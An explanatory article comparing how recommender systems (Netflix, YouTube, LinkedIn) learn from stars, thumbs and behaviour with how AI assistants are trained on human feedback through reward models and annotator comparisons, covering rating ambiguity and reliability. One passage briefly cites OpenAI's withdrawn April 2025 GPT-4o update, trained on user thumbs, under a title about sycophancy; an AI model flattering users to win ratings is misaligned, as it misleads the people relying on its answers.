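# Star ratings, thumbs and implicit signals: what recommender systems learned, and what carries over to human feedback for AI assistants

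## How recommenders and AI assistants learn from people

A recommender system is software that picks a few items a particular person may want from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through, such as films on Netflix, products on Amazon or posts on LinkedIn. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a reply instead. Developers of both need evidence of what people like, and they now gather much of it in the same ways. For example, Netflix subscribers can give a film a thumbs up or down, and ChatGPT users can do the same for a reply. Recommender engineers have worked with such signals for about three decades and have published a good deal about where they go wrong, while assistant developers have had only a few years with them. How much of the recommender engineers' experience applies to assistants depends partly on how each system turns a person's reaction into a change in what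 it shows or writes.

Recommenders and AI assistants can learn from explicit feedback and implicit signals. Explicit feedback is a judgement a person knowingly gives, such as a star rating, a thumb, a survey answer or a choice between two items. Implicit signals are behaviour from which a system infers a preference. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) lists purchases, browsing history, search patterns and mouse movements as examples. With an assistant, implicit signals might include rephrasing a question or closing the window. A rater is anyone who gives explicit feedback, and an annotator is a rater whom a company pays to judge AI responses under written guidelines. User feedback means explicit feedback or implicit signals from the people using a product.

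### Predicting the missing ratings

Film ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and a number of stars in each cell where the user has rated the film. Most cells are empty, because nobody watches more than a small fraction of the catalogue. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, released such a table for a public contest, with more than 100 million ratings from about 500,000 customers on more than 17,000 films. The table had about 8.5 billion cells, so customers had filled in little more than 1 per cent of it, and the recommender had to predict the rest.

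The method that did best at this is matrix factorisation. It gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Koren and colleagues write the prediction as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_i is how far film i's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and b_u is the same for user u's ratings. In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than that, and Joe, a critical viewer, usually gives 0.3 less. These three parts give a first guess of 3.9 for Joe's rating of *Titanic*. The last part, q_i · p_u, covers personal taste. The list q_i describes the film, the list p_u describes the user, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

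A toy case with three users and three films shows how the gaps get filled:

| | Courtroom drama | War film | Slapstick comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | ? | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | ? |

If each list has just one number, the system might settle on +1 for the drama and the war film and −1 for the comedy, with taste numbers of +1.5 for Ana, −1 for Ben and +0.7 for Carla. The average rating is about 3.3, and we assume that Ana rates 0.2 above it, Ben 0.3 below it and Carla right at it, with film offsets of zero. For Ana and the drama, the formula then gives 3.3 + 0.2 + (1 × 1.5) = 5.0, which matches her actual rating. It also reproduces the other six known ratings and predicts the two missing ones, 5.0 for Ana and the war film and 2.6 for Carla and the comedy. The system gave the drama and the war film the same +1 because Ben disliked both and Carla liked both, without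 being told that both films are serious.

Real systems use longer lists, typically of 20 to 100 numbers according to Koren and colleagues, and many of those numbers don't correspond to anything a person could name. To find them, the software starts with arbitrary values. It predicts a rating it already has, measures the error, adjusts the user's and the film's numbers slightly to reduce that error, and moves on to the next rating. A penalty on large values keeps the system from inferring too much about a user who has rated only a few films.

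Netflix scored the contest by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a Caltech article on the contest, gives the example of a single prediction of three stars for a film that somebody gave four, which has an RMSE of 1. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so three perfect predictions and one that is two stars off also have an RMSE of 1, the same as four predictions that are each one star off. Netflix's system had an RMSE of 0.9514 on the contest data, and the company offered a million dollars to the first team to cut that by a tenth, to 0.8563.

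### From predicted stars to predicted behaviour

A team won the Netflix Prize in 2009 with a blend of hundreds of models, but Netflix never used the full blend. In *Big & Personal* (2013), an account from inside the company, Xavier Amatriain explains that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work, and that Netflix had by then moved its focus beyond predicting ratings. He calls RMSE, the contest's error measure, a "proxy question" because the company wanted better recommendations and chose a stand-in that outsiders could measure.

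Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) recall in *The Netflix Recommender System* that when Netflix sent DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a disc at all. Streaming let Netflix log what each member watched, on which device, at what hour and how intensively, and also which recommendations the member saw and passed over. The software's task therefore shifted from predicting how many stars a member would give a film to choosing and ordering the titles the member would be most likely to play and enjoy. The predicted rating became just one input to the ranking. In the simplest possible ranking score, Amatriain adds it to the film's general popularity, each multiplied by a weight that the software learns from past cases.

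A table of ratings is mostly blank, but a table of viewing, an implicit signal, has an entry in every cell, because each member either watched a given title or did not. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008) that such data gives little evidence of what people dislike, since a member who didn't watch a film may never have come across it. A common remedy is to record only "probably likes" or "probably not interested", with a degree of confidence that rises if, say, the member keeps returning to a series.

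*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that ranks most of LinkedIn's feed. The model takes as input up to 1,000 of the posts a member was most recently shown, and what the member did with each. For each candidate post, it estimates the chances that the member will linger on it past a set time, like it, comment on it or share it. It then ranks the posts by a weighted sum of those chances.

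The weight given to each signal can change which post ranks first. Suppose a reader has a 30 per cent chance of lingering on post A and a 2 per cent chance of commenting on it, while the figures for post B are 20 and 5 per cent. If a comment counts five times as much as lingering, B ranks first, with a score of 0.45 to A's 0.40. If a comment counts only twice as much, A ranks first, with 0.34 to B's 0.30.

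These actions are collectively called engagement, which covers anything a user does to an item, from clicking on it to spending time viewing it. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted engagement. They would like to weight the predicted actions in whatever way best keeps users coming back, but there is no agreed method for finding those weights. Some platforms also use explicit feedback. They ask a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and add that prediction to the ranking score.

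### Training an assistant on comparisons

An assistant starts out as a language model that can do little more than continue a text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". An untuned Llama model from Meta completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with loosely connected text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. A model that has gone through post-training, the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and then stops.

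The classic method for turning the first kind of model into the second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. They first wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate such answers.

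Next, OpenAI had annotators rank several of the model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts (the text a user types in) in order of preference. The basic unit is the pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two responses is better. Ranking is a quick way to collect many of these at once, since ordering four responses gives six comparisons and ordering nine gives 36.

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score s, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

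P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas "four stars out of five" is at least meant to have one.

The reward model supplies the scores. Developers usually make it by replacing the final layer of a language model so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. In training, it scores both responses in a pair, and the software adjusts it so that the formula gives the annotator's choice a higher probability. If the model gave A a 73 per cent chance, the correction is small when the annotator picked A and much larger when the annotator picked B. After enough pairs, the reward model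 can score responses that no annotator has seen.

Scoring responses with the reward model instead of annotators makes the last stage affordable. The assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the annotators judged. One shortcut is direct preference optimisation, which spread in late 2023 and trains the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Another is to have the assistant write several responses and train it on the one with the highest score.

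Unlike matrix factorisation, which includes the terms b_u and p_u for the individual user, the standard reward model has no user terms. It therefore gives a response the same score whoever asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the scores reflect the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

### Where assistants collect feedback now

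Annotators are still a main source of feedback, but chat products have added others. ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company used these ratings as a reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days. Claude users can also rate replies, and Anthropic's researchers study the ratings. In Meta's assistant, users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict those hearts, which appear on about 0.1 per cent of messages, and combined it with two others that learned from annotators, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The paper classes the heart as an implicit signal, but it fits better under explicit feedback because the user gives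 it knowingly.

Before a release, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, giving a small group of users the new model while the rest keep the old one. The company then compares thumbs ratings, usage patterns, and users' choices between two responses shown side by side. Annotators make the same kind of side-by-side choice, but they are paid and follow guidelines.

Some developers also use behavioural logs to train chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained small models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment about the reply. They ended up using only two of these predictions, continuing and thumbs-up, to help select training examples. Annotators' pairwise choices remained the primary reward,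 because the team could control their quality and found the user signals noisy even after heavy filtering.

A user's next message can serve as feedback. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads the user's reply and scores the assistant's attempt 100 if it was exactly right, 80 if acceptable, 20 if it needed adjustment, or 0 if wrong. The model can return no score if the user's reaction is unclear.

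It is harder to tell how much human feedback still matters, because companies say little about how much of their training relies on it. RLHF dominated discussion of post-training in early 2023. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert calls it "just one piece" of the process. Another piece, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check (such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass its tests), takes a growing share of the computing power. Developers also generate training examples from written principles, which they call specifications or constitutions. Even so, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic and two partner institutions, that human feedback "continues to play a central role".

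The two statements are compatible. A program can check a proof or code, but it has no correct answer to compare against when judging whether a reply to a grieving user was tactful or an explanation was pitched at the right level. Lambert sees preference training as mainly for qualities like these, which are matters of style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Human feedback therefore probably shapes how a new model talks to people more than it shapes the model's skill at mathematics. Conversation is also where an assistant's users most resemble a recommender's users.

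The signals in use on the two sides differ in who gives them and in how much effort they take:

| Signal | Who gives it | What it costs the giver |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Viewers and shoppers who choose to rate | Picking a point on a scale, usually after finishing the film or using the product |
| Thumbs | Viewers, and users of an assistant | One tap |
| Reaction, such as a heart | Users of a chat product | Holding a finger on the message and choosing a symbol |
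| Pairwise comparison | Mostly annotators, sometimes users who see two responses | Reading both responses and deciding; annotators receive pay for it |
| Survey | Users whom the platform samples, often at random | An interruption, and a question to read and answer |
| Behaviour | Everyone who uses the product | No effort beyond using it |

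## What raters think they are being asked: why YouTube and Netflix dropped stars

Stars and thumbs usually come without a written question, so people have to decide for themselves what a rating means. Suppose a Netflix member has just finished an acclaimed but harrowing documentary about a famine. She might give it five stars to tell other viewers that it is a good and important film, three because she admired it but didn't enjoy watching it, or one to tell the recommender not to show her similar films. Each rating would be sincere, but the software receives only the number, and matrix factorisation would treat any of them as a measure of her taste.

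YouTube and Netflix both dropped five-star ratings after years of use, partly because viewers did not use the stars as the companies had expected.

### YouTube's five-star videos

In 2009 YouTube published a graph of its videos by star rating and reported in the accompanying blog post, *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*, that the overwhelming majority had five stars. The following year the company told eWeek that more than 90 per cent had five stars, most of the rest had one, and very few people gave ratings in between. With so little variation, the stars could hardly help anyone choose what to watch. Yet a YouTube employee told TechNewsWorld that people had taken them for a good indicator of a video's value.

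YouTube's explanation was that people act on a great video and are indifferent to anything less. In its view, viewers used the stars as a "seal of approval", much as they used the buttons for sharing a video or adding it to their favourites. If that is right, few viewers were trying to grade videos, which is what the middle of the scale was for. The graph also fits other explanations, such as that people mostly watch videos they expect to like.

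In its 2009 post, YouTube asked whether thumbs would work better, and in March 2010 it replaced the stars with like and dislike buttons. YouTube's *New video page launches for all users* (2010) lists the change among many others, including new layouts for comments, playlists and suggested videos, so the buttons' effect on ratings would have been hard to isolate. YouTube also introduced a list called "Videos I Liked". A like could then serve as both public approval and a personal bookmark, so the new buttons were simpler than stars but not much clearer in meaning.

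### Netflix and the critic effect

The stars next to a film on Netflix showed the rating that Netflix predicted for that particular member, but many people took them for an average of everybody's ratings, as on Amazon. Cameron Johnson, who oversaw the switch to thumbs, explains in Business Insider's *Netflix has replaced its 5-star rating system with 'thumbs up, thumbs down'* that this gave members little reason to rate. They thought their rating would barely change the average, when it would have improved their own recommendations.

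Johnson also complained that people became critics when they saw stars. They tried to judge a show's objective worth instead of saying how much they had enjoyed it, so they might give a guilty-pleasure sitcom a low rating and then keep watching it. According to Variety, Netflix vice-president Todd Yellin similarly told journalists in March 2017 that members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watch the silly films more often.

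The critic effect is plausible, but Netflix has offered only anecdotes for it, no figures. The ratings in the documentary example may instead have been accurate reports of how much people liked the films. A person can love a film about a famine and still not want to watch one after work. If so, the ratings measured enjoyment correctly, but Netflix needed to predict what people would want to play next.

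Netflix tested thumbs on several hundred thousand members in 2016 and received three times as many ratings as with stars. It dropped stars in April 2017. In Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, Johnson says the ratings increased because people who see thumbs know that they are teaching the system about their tastes.

That may be part of the reason, but the switch changed several things at once. Members had two options instead of five. A thumbs-down removed the title from the member's home page, which gave people a practical reason to press it. Netflix also replaced the predicted stars with a "% Match" score, which is harder to mistake for an average. The company did not say which of these changes members in the test saw, or whether the extra ratings came from new raters or from the same people rating more.

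The 200 per cent figure is therefore good evidence about the volume of ratings, but it doesn't measure accuracy or satisfaction. Three times as many ratings could still produce worse predictions if each one carried much less information. Johnson did say that thumbs were more in line with what people actually play, which would be evidence of accuracy if Netflix had published the comparison. Even then, it would only show that thumbs predict viewing, and a member might watch more sitcoms than she wants to.

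Shops have a reason to keep stars because they use ratings differently. Someone buying a kettle wants to know whether it leaks, and earlier buyers can tell them that even if their tastes differ. Johnson's post also notes that reviewers on shopping sites help other people and aren't necessarily trying to get better suggestions for themselves. Netflix saw it as a fault that stars led people to rate like critics, but Amazon wants its customers to do that.

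Subscribers told Netflix that thumbs up and thumbs down were too binary, according to TechSpot's *Super Like*, and in April 2022 the company added a double thumbs-up after almost a year of testing. Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* describes the new button almost entirely by what it does for the member. Someone who loved *Bridgerton*, for example, might see more shows with the same cast or from the same production company. The button brought back some of the gradation of stars, but Netflix presented it as a way to adjust recommendations.

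### Ratings as instructions

YouTube's dislike button had a public counter until November 2021, so pressing it also sent a message to other people. Some viewers used the count to decide whether a video was worth watching. Others organised attacks to drive it up, often on small channels. When YouTube hid the number in an experiment but kept the button, these attacks became less common, and the company then made the counts private everywhere. YouTube said viewers could still use the button to "tune their recommendations" and give creators private feedback.

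The dislike button may not have done much to tune recommendations. *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want* (Lodewick, 2022) reported on research that found the button failed to keep unwanted videos away. A viewer could therefore press it as an instruction to the recommender and have it count as little more than an opinion.

YouTube has since tried to separate the two meanings on Shorts, its short vertical videos. Android Central's *YouTube Shorts starts a 'dislike' test* describes an experiment from late 2025 that merged "Dislike" and "Not interested" into one option, with some users seeing one label and some the other. In June 2026 YouTube announced that it was retiring the dislike button on Shorts because a dislike could mean anything from "poor audio quality" to "not my cup of tea". Poor audio is a fault in the video that would bother most people,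 while the other complaint is only a matter of taste. Viewers can still choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend this channel", and a heart replaces the thumbs-up. According to PPC Land, people who choose "Not interested" are now also asked why. Longer videos and live streams keep the dislike button.

In one experiment, people adjusted their ratings to what they thought the software would do with them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a music player built for the study. The researchers told some participants that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened to each song. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second.

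The researchers had promised only half of the participants personal recommendations at the end, and that half behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. This suggests that people were trying to influence what they would get, rather than just doing what the experimenters seemed to want. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did this on their own accounts. Some ignored songs or videos they liked, for fear of getting too many similar ones.

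This makes it hard to treat a like as a report of enjoyment. A person who enjoys a cat video but doesn't want a feed full of cats won't press like, and the system will count that as a lack of interest. She might press like if she believed it would change her feed less.

### How platforms word their surveys

A platform can remove some of the ambiguity by asking users an explicit question. If someone likes a photograph of a singer at the Grammys, the platform can't tell whether they liked the singer, the ceremony or the dress, but it can ask. Cunningham and colleagues collected experience with such surveys at a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several participants had often found significant differences between users' answers about their own reactions and their judgements about everybody else. For example, answers to "Do you like this post?" differed from answers to "Is this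 post good for the world?", and answers to "Does this post make you angry?" differed from answers about whether it would make people in general angry.

Participants also reported that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Part of the problem is that a mildly amusing post and a superb one both count as "worth your time". One remedy is to make most of the options strongly positive. A YouTube survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", so a viewer who thought a video was merely good would choose the second-lowest option. These are practitioners' recollections, and the workshop's write-up doesn't report how much the wording changed people's answers.

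Platforms also have some control over the result because they choose the wording. Several platforms tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers correlated with quality measures they already used. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company could look for an innocuous question that would justify a controversial change to its ranking. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey may still have been useful, but its results would be weak evidence that users independently agreed with Facebook's idea of quality.

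### What "better" means to an annotator

Annotators, unlike Netflix members, usually get a written question. Netflix worried that its members would rate as critics, but that worry makes little sense for annotators, who are judging replies to questions somebody else asked. Their difficulty is knowing which standard to judge by. Suppose a user writes that he is about to quit his job to become a musician, and one reply cheers him on while another asks about his savings. An annotator who has to pick the "better" reply could choose the one she would like to receive, the one she thinks would serve him best, or the one she thinks the company wants.

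Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear which of several jobs annotators are doing. Annotators might stand in for the designers and apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time for. They might supply evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they might act as a kind of small legislature, with the right to decide on the public's behalf how the system should behave. Coyne gives examples of wording that would point annotators one way or another:

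| Question to the annotator | What should settle the answer |
|---|---|
| "Which best fits company policy?" | The developer's views |
| "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | The facts |
| "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Public opinion |
| "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | The annotator's own decision |

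Early projects at OpenAI and Anthropic took nearly opposite approaches. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI researchers said they were training the model on their own preferences. They favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time, and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and did not filter them by agreement. The same label could therefore record an annotator's guess at the employer's opinion in OpenAI's data and the annotator's own opinion in Anthropic's.

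Even a developer with a clear aim may not convey it to annotators. Coyne quotes an instruction from the InstructGPT project to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and points out that it doesn't specify whose idea of harm annotators should apply. He expects such instructions to produce a "hodgepodge" of answers to different questions, and thinks this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. He bases this on the wording of the instructions and did not test it on annotators.

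*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as something the user can act on. If two annotators want different things from an assistant, the developer might give each a different assistant, but if they only understood "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the question. Asking the same annotator again won't show which kind of disagreement it is, because a person can apply an idiosyncratic reading every time.

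One person can also switch between readings. In PRISM, a public dataset, an annotator scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 out of 100 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Nobody asked the annotator, so this is a guess, but it would explain the gap without assuming the annotator was careless.

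Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested the effect of wording directly, though with routes in a simple driving game rather than chat replies. Participants first learned the scoring: each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. They then compared pairs of short routes. One group was asked which path they preferred, another which had "better immediate outcomes", and another which reflected "better decision-making". The last two questions can have different answers, because a route that collects a coin while heading away from the goal has the better immediate outcome but reflects worse decision-making.

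The wording about immediate outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift towards choosing the route that had earned more points so far. The wording about decision-making had a smaller effect that could have been chance. In a follow-up with an element of luck, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to where the car ended up. Instead, the question significantly shifted people towards judging the quality of the driver's decisions. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the follow-up suggests that developers may not be able to predict how rewording a question will affect the answers.

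*AIR* (2025) suggests that the wording of instructions sometimes matters little. A language model acted as the annotator, scoring replies singly or in pairs, with or without detailed guidance and explanations. Models trained on the resulting labels averaged between 40.7 and 42.7 across five benchmarks, up from 34.0 before this training. Every instruction tested brought most of the improvement, and the plainest did best. However, a paid contractor may try to guess what the employer wants, which a language model doesn't do in the same way, and benchmark averages could miss changes in tone or in willingness to disagree with the user. The result is reassuring about general ability but leaves open how much instructions to human annotators affect an assistant's manner.

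Annotators may also treat a label as an instruction, as the music listeners did with their likes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. A developer who wants to know what people like should probably not remind them that their answers will train a model, though the reminder may help in finding out how they think an assistant should behave.

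### The thumb in a chat window

A user who rates a chatbot's reply has less guidance than an annotator. A thumbs-down may mean that the reply was wrong, preachy or too long, or that the assistant correctly refused a request. A thumbs-up could mean that the code worked or that the user liked the opening compliment. YouTube decided that a dislike on a short video was too vague to be useful, and a chat reply can go wrong in more ways.

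Users may also be mistaken about what their rating will change. Netflix argued that people understand thumbs as a way to teach the system their own taste, and on Netflix that understanding was correct. Someone who brings it to ChatGPT might press thumbs-up to mean "talk to me like this". But OpenAI's April 2025 update used thumbs to train one model for everybody, so the user's rating also influenced how ChatGPT would talk to other people. In that respect the thumb was more like an Amazon review than a Netflix rating, although Amazon reviewers know they are advising others.

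Some of these problems look fixable. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators and the question to suit each one, so that judgements of truth and manners don't get mixed up. A chat product could similarly let users choose from a few reasons after they give a thumbs up or down, as YouTube now does with "Not interested", and tell them whether their feedback will affect only their own assistant or everyone's. The extra step would probably mean less feedback, and many users still couldn't tell whether a confident reply was correct.

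## Reliability: does the same person give the same rating twice?

Reliability is the degree to which a rater gives the same item the same rating a second time. It limits how well any system can predict ratings, however much data the system has. An ambiguous rating can still be reliable. The viewer who gives the famine documentary five stars because it is an important film might do so every time she is asked. Another viewer might give it four stars on a quiet Sunday and three after a bad day at work, without having changed his mind about the film, which would make his ratings less reliable than hers.

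### Measuring consistency

Psychologists who design tests measure reliability with a model called classical test theory. It treats a rating X as the sum of two parts. The true score T is the average rating a person would give if she could rate the film afresh many times, and the error E varies at random from one occasion to the next:

X = T + E

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings (the average squared distance from their mean) that comes from true scores:

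reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Reliability runs from 0, where the ratings are pure noise, to 1, where people repeat their ratings exactly. Nobody can observe a true score, but if people rate the same films on two occasions, and the errors are independent and equally large each time, the correlation between the two sets of ratings equals the reliability.

The ratio depends on the films as well as on the rater. Suppose the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is one star for a woman's true scores and half a star for her errors. Her reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If she starts watching only films she expects to love, the standard deviation of her true scores might fall to half a star, and her reliability would then fall to 0.5 even though her errors stayed the same size. Knowing the size of the error in stars is therefore useful too.

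A reliable rating isn't necessarily valid. The viewer may always give the famine documentary five stars, and that rating may still be a poor guide to what she will play next. Reliability also doesn't require people to agree with each other, so two friends can each give the same ratings every time and differ about every film. Ratings like theirs are useful to a recommender, because it personalises by finding lasting differences between people.

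### Experiments in re-rating

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) reports one of the earliest tests. Users of an email-based film recommender received a list of 500 titles and rated the ones they had seen from 1 to 10. Six weeks after 100 early users had sent in their ratings, the researchers asked them to rate the same list again. Only 22 did, and the researchers dropped three of them because their two sets of ratings matched perfectly, which they took as a sign of copying. For the remaining 19 people, the correlation between the two sets was 0.83.

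About 17 per cent of the variance in these ratings was therefore noise. Hill and colleagues call the figure a rough estimate, and it may be too low for the average user. The service's users had rated 183 films each on average, and people willing to go through such a list twice are probably more careful than most.

In 2009 Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver had people rate the same films three times, with the films in varying orders. They measured the inconsistency as RMSE, the Netflix Prize's measure, by treating one session's ratings as predictions of another's. The RMSE ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156, depending on the comparison. In a 2011 patent application, *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues reported that people were typically less consistent in the middle of the scale than at its ends.

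The order of the films can matter because people judge by comparison. A decent thriller might get three stars after several great films and four after several bad ones. The time between sessions can also affect measured reliability. People may remember their earlier answers and repeat them if the sessions are close together, which makes them look more reliable than they are. After a long gap, some will have changed their minds about a film, and the calculation will count that real change as noise.

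Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, tried to weaken the effect of memory. They had 67 people rate ten film and television trailers in five rounds, but recorded the ratings for only five of them and used the rest to blur people's memory of their earlier answers. In about 35 per cent of cases, a person gave a trailer the same rating all five times. In about half, they used two different ratings, and in the remaining 15 per cent three or more. The inconsistency was small for all but a few people, whose ratings varied a lot.

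### The lowest possible error

Suppose a recommender always predicts a user's true score for a film, T. If the user's rating is T + E, the prediction is off by E. Over many ratings, the recommender's RMSE equals s, the standard deviation of the errors. Predictions that differ from the true score by d raise the average squared error from s² to s² + d², so no recommender can be expected to achieve an RMSE below s.

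Researchers call this floor the magic barrier. The phrase comes from *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004), a survey by Herlocker and three colleagues. They noticed that many new algorithms reached an average error of about 0.73 stars on film ratings, and that well-tuned algorithms of different kinds did about equally well. They speculated that the natural variability of ratings might be preventing further progress. Jasberg and Sizov show that extra ratings help locate the barrier more precisely but don't lower it.

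Both ratings in a re-rating experiment contain noise, so the gap between them is E₁ − E₂, which doesn't measure s directly. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the average squared gap is 2s² and the RMSE between the two ratings is √2 × s. Dividing the 2009 figures by √2 gives a floor of 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

Two papers got this factor wrong in opposite directions, using the same 6,299 re-ratings by 306 users of the film site Moviepilot. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (Bellogín, Said and de Vries) uses the raw gap between the two ratings, which makes the floor too high by a factor of 1.41. *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) uses each rating's distance from the average of the two, which makes the floor too low by the same factor. If someone rates a film 3 and later 4, the first method puts the noise at 1 and the second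 at 0.5, while the formula above gives about 0.71.

The team that won the Netflix Prize had an RMSE of 0.8567 on the hidden ratings that decided the contest. This was just over a tenth better than Netflix's own system, which did slightly worse on these ratings than on the public leaderboard. If the noise floor was between 0.39 and 0.58, noise made up between 21 and 45 per cent of the winner's squared error, and the rest was in principle predictable.

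That comparison is loose, because the noise and the prediction error come from different people. Participants in an experiment rate many films in one sitting and know that researchers are watching. Netflix customers rated at home over several years, sometimes long after seeing the film, and two people might have shared an account. Their ratings were probably noisier, which would raise the floor. Jasberg and Sizov estimated the floor at 0.6687 by assuming that Netflix ratings were as noisy as their trailer ratings. Noise would then account for about 61 per cent of the winner's squared error, but opinions of a two-minute trailer may well be less stable than opinions of a whole film. The winner's error was still some way above the floor on all of these estimates.

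Hill and colleagues had worked out a similar limit in terms of correlation. A perfect predictor would output the true scores, and the correlation between true scores and actual ratings is the square root of the reliability, here √0.83 = 0.91. Their system's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with actual ratings, so they concluded that substantial improvements might be possible.

Noise also makes it harder to tell which of two good systems is better. In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), Jasberg and Sizov calculated the chance that two teams on the final leaderboard would have swapped places if customers had rated the films again. It was 24 per cent for third and fourth place, and 41 to 50 per cent for any two teams in places nine to twelve. In their view, luck might have decided who entered the top ten.

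They probably overstate the role of luck. Their formula treats each team's score as if it came from a separate batch of ratings, but every team predicted the same ones. If a customer carelessly gave one star to a film he liked, that rating worsened the scores of all the good systems, mostly by similar amounts. The differences between teams' scores therefore vary less by chance than the scores themselves.

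### Finding and reducing the noise

Both Moviepilot papers describe a way to identify inconsistent users without asking anyone to rate twice. They measure how much a user's ratings vary within a category of films, such as a genre, on the theory that someone with settled tastes will rate similar films alike. Users with more scattered ratings tended to be less consistent when they re-rated films, with a correlation of about 0.4. Their ratings were also harder to predict. When Bellogín and colleagues split the users of another film site, MovieLens, in half by this measure, the same recommender had an RMSE of 0.974 for the steadier half and 1.195 for the rest.

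However, someone who gives almost every film four stars will look consistent and be easy to predict, even if her occasional threes and fives are random. The Moviepilot results fit this explanation, since the overall spread of a user's ratings predicted inconsistency about as well as the spread within genres did. Such a user has a low error floor, measured in stars, but her ratings may carry little information about which films she prefers.

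A more direct remedy is to clean a set of ratings by having users rate some films again, as Amatriain, Pujol and two colleagues proposed in *Rate it again* (RecSys conference, 2009). They report very significant gains in accuracy, and suggest that a second rating of one film can sometimes be worth more than a first rating of another.

Their patent application describes a system that keeps the rating if the two match. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the system deletes the original, since neither seems trustworthy. If they differ by less, it keeps whichever is closer to the middle of the scale, because a mild rating has less influence on recommendations and so does less harm if it is wrong.

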